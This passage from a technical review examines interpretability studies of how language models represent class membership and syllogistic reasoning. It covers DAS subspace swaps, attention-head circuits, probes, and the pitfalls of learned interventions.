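Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from the drop between all questions and hard ones that taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models. They also trained DAS only on easy questions, where taxonomy and similarity predict the same answer. With SPoSE, Mistral's best IIA was 0.91 on new easy questions and 0.68 on hard ones. With word senses, it was 0.93 on new easy questions and 0.81 on hard ones. They take this as a sign that the learned subspace relied on similarity when the training data allowed it.

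But the scores on hard questions are also evidence that similarity is not the whole explanation. Each class has equal numbers of hard subclasses and hard non-members, and every hard subclass is less similar to the class than every hard non-member. A rule that answers yes above some level of similarity can therefore answer at most half of the hard questions correctly. All the scores in the table are higher than that, and those for word senses are much higher. The subspaces must contain information about class membership that these two measures do not capture.

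The drop may come from the models' own mistakes. IIA compares the answer after a swap with the correct answer, so even a swap that perfectly transferred the model's judgement would score lower wherever that judgement was wrong. The larger Gemma answered 85% of the SPoSE questions correctly, and about a third of the test questions were hard. If it got 95% of the easy ones right, it would have got only about 66% of the hard ones, almost exactly its IIA of 0.67. In that case, the drop would show that taxonomy and similarity both affect the judgement, which we already know from the models' answers, but two separate states in earlier layers could still feed that judgement. A stronger test would be to train one subspace for taxonomy and another for similarity, then check whether swapping one leaves the effect of the other unchanged.

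Rodriguez and colleagues also reversed the questions, asking whether birds are daxable given that robins are. Yes is a reasonable guess here, but it doesn't follow from the premise. Reversing the nouns changed the answer from yes to no for only 24% of subclass pairs in the smaller Gemma and 49% in the larger one, with Mistral and Llama in between.

They then took swaps that had changed a no to a yes and tried them on the reversed questions. At the second noun, these swaps produced a yes only 7 to 8% of the time in the larger Gemma and 6 to 16% in Llama, compared with 71 to 77% in the smaller Gemma. The subspace in the larger Gemma seems to depend on which class is broader. But without any swap, that model answered yes to about half of the reversed questions, so something outside this subspace probably contributes to those answers.

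### Circuits for syllogisms

Other researchers look for a circuit, a set of model components that together perform a task. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for one in GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters, using prompts such as

All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are

The model should prefer C to B. To find the relevant attention heads, they changed the second B to another letter, which breaks the chain, and then restored activations from the original prompt one place at a time.

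In the circuit Kim and colleagues found, some early heads wrongly favour B because the prompt has already followed "All A are" with B. Other heads detect that B occurs twice, and a head in layer 11 then corrects the error by lowering the score for B. Later heads carry C to the end of the prompt. Performance fell when Kim and colleagues replaced the outputs of these heads with their averages. It recovered fully when they kept these heads and averaged out the others instead.

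This circuit matches terms in the prompt and needs no stored knowledge of classes. It may not represent the subclass relation. Given "All A are B" and "All C are B", suppressing the repeated term would favour "all A are C", which doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues tested 15 forms of syllogism, all valid, so their results can't rule out that the circuit just suppresses the repeated term.

When Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with words, stored knowledge affected the result. The circuit alone was still enough for true premises (men, humans, mortal), but not for false ones (pilots, people, blond). Changing the first term, which shouldn't matter, lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 0.66 on average with words and by almost nothing with letters. They attribute this to other heads that carry knowledge of the world. In this task, that knowledge interferes with a chain that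 the prompt already states in full. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found that most of the models it tested still did better when logic agreed with intuition.

Kim and colleagues found similar patterns in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, and a variant of them in two small Qwen2.5 models. A more recent circuit study, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), concerns logical relations between whole statements, not between classes.

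### Invented ontologies

In *How to think step-by-step* (2024), Dutta, Singh and colleagues studied longer chains in Llama 2 7B. In one of their problems, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model has to determine whether Max is bright. The model writes out its reasoning before answering. The problems come from a generator introduced in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022). The generator builds a tree of classes, derives a proof from it, then turns both into sentences.

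These problems combine instance-of with subclass, as in the chain from Babe Ruth to athlete. But Dutta and colleagues analysed both links as "A is B", so their results don't show whether the model treats them differently. The heads they had selected for drawing conclusions could also choose the next step and copy statements, although the researchers had expected separate heads for each task. About 400 of the model's 1,024 heads were enough to keep over 90% of its accuracy.

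They also trained probes to tell whether two invented terms were related, unrelated or related by a negative statement such as "A is not B". A linear probe failed, but a four-layer network succeeded, with the best results between the model's layers 10 and 15. A probe that powerful may have computed part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. It could also have detected that two terms came from the same sentence, as the related terms did. From layer 16 onwards, several attention heads wrote the answer at the same time, some taking it from the question and others from the reasoning the model had already written.

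Dutta and colleagues used invented terms to keep the model from relying on stored facts. Their results therefore concern how a model follows a taxonomy given in its prompt. Removing an attention head doesn't isolate the effect of a class, because it also removes everything else the head carries.

### Training a new taxonomy into a model

One can also intervene on what a model learns. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) mixed statements about eight invented things into the training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The things formed a three-level tree, and those on the same branch shared properties, but the text never named the classes. For a given thing, the models then gave a new property of its closest relative a higher probability than properties of more distant things. This difference disappeared when the researchers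 left out the shared properties.

In a further test, they trained models with about a billion parameters on the shared properties alone and introduced the new properties only in the prompt. The models again favoured the closest relative, so knowledge stored in training can guide an inference about a new property. But the inference is from one member of a class to another, and members that share properties are also similar, so a model could make it from similarity alone, without representing the class. Sobotka and colleagues recovered the whole tree from OLMo 2 1B's activations by grouping similar vectors, but they didn't edit the activations to test whether the model relied on this structure.

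### Effects that a learned swap can create

A successful swap doesn't guarantee that the model normally relies on the subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a small network that turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. In normal use, the first number has no effect and the second is always 0, so the output depends only on the third.

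If the base is 0 and the source is 1, swapping along the direction halfway between the first two numbers changes the base's vector from (0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The output becomes 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as for the source. The swap uses a difference in the first number to change the second, which the network never does itself. DAS could do the same with a record of "is a kind of" that the model doesn't use. One check is to remove the part of the direction that can't affect the output. Here that leaves only the second number, which is 0 for both inputs, so the effect vanishes. Researchers disagree about how well this account explains a real case.

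Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing a learned swap with an untrained swap of the entire activation vector at the same place. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of the perpendicular parts of a change add up to the effect of the whole change. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

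In a test on film reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, intervening on a direction that DAS learned from activations just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Changing only the training objective, from rewarding ever larger effects to matching the effect of replacing the input, removed most of the excess. Comparing an intervention with a full replacement wouldn't catch every artificial effect, though, because the misleading swap and the full swap both give 1 in the three-number network.

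Rodriguez and colleagues report no full swap, but they ran a control in which DAS had to make the model favour "chart" in place of yes and "view" in place of no. Mistral's best score with SPoSE was 0.77, compared with 0.83 for the real answers, even though these words have nothing to do with the question. The effect was weak, since neither word became the model's top prediction. Still, DAS could connect information about the classes to arbitrary words, which makes the 0.83 less impressive. Mistral's best IIA with word senses, 0.88, was also higher than its accuracy without intervention, 0.84. That gap could come from choosing the best position, or DAS may have learned part of the task.

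The results may also depend on the prompt. For each model, Rodriguez and colleagues used the template that gave the best answers. With a different template, the smaller Gemma distinguished the two directions much better, changing its answer to no for 55% of the reversed pairs instead of 24%. Reversed swaps at the second noun succeeded 22–27% of the time with that template, compared with 71–77% with the original. The paper doesn't mention keeping any of the broad classes out of training, so a subspace that works for birds and tools might fail for a class it wasn't trained on. All the pairs relate one class to another, so the experiments don't test instance-of relations, such as Babe Ruth to baseball player.
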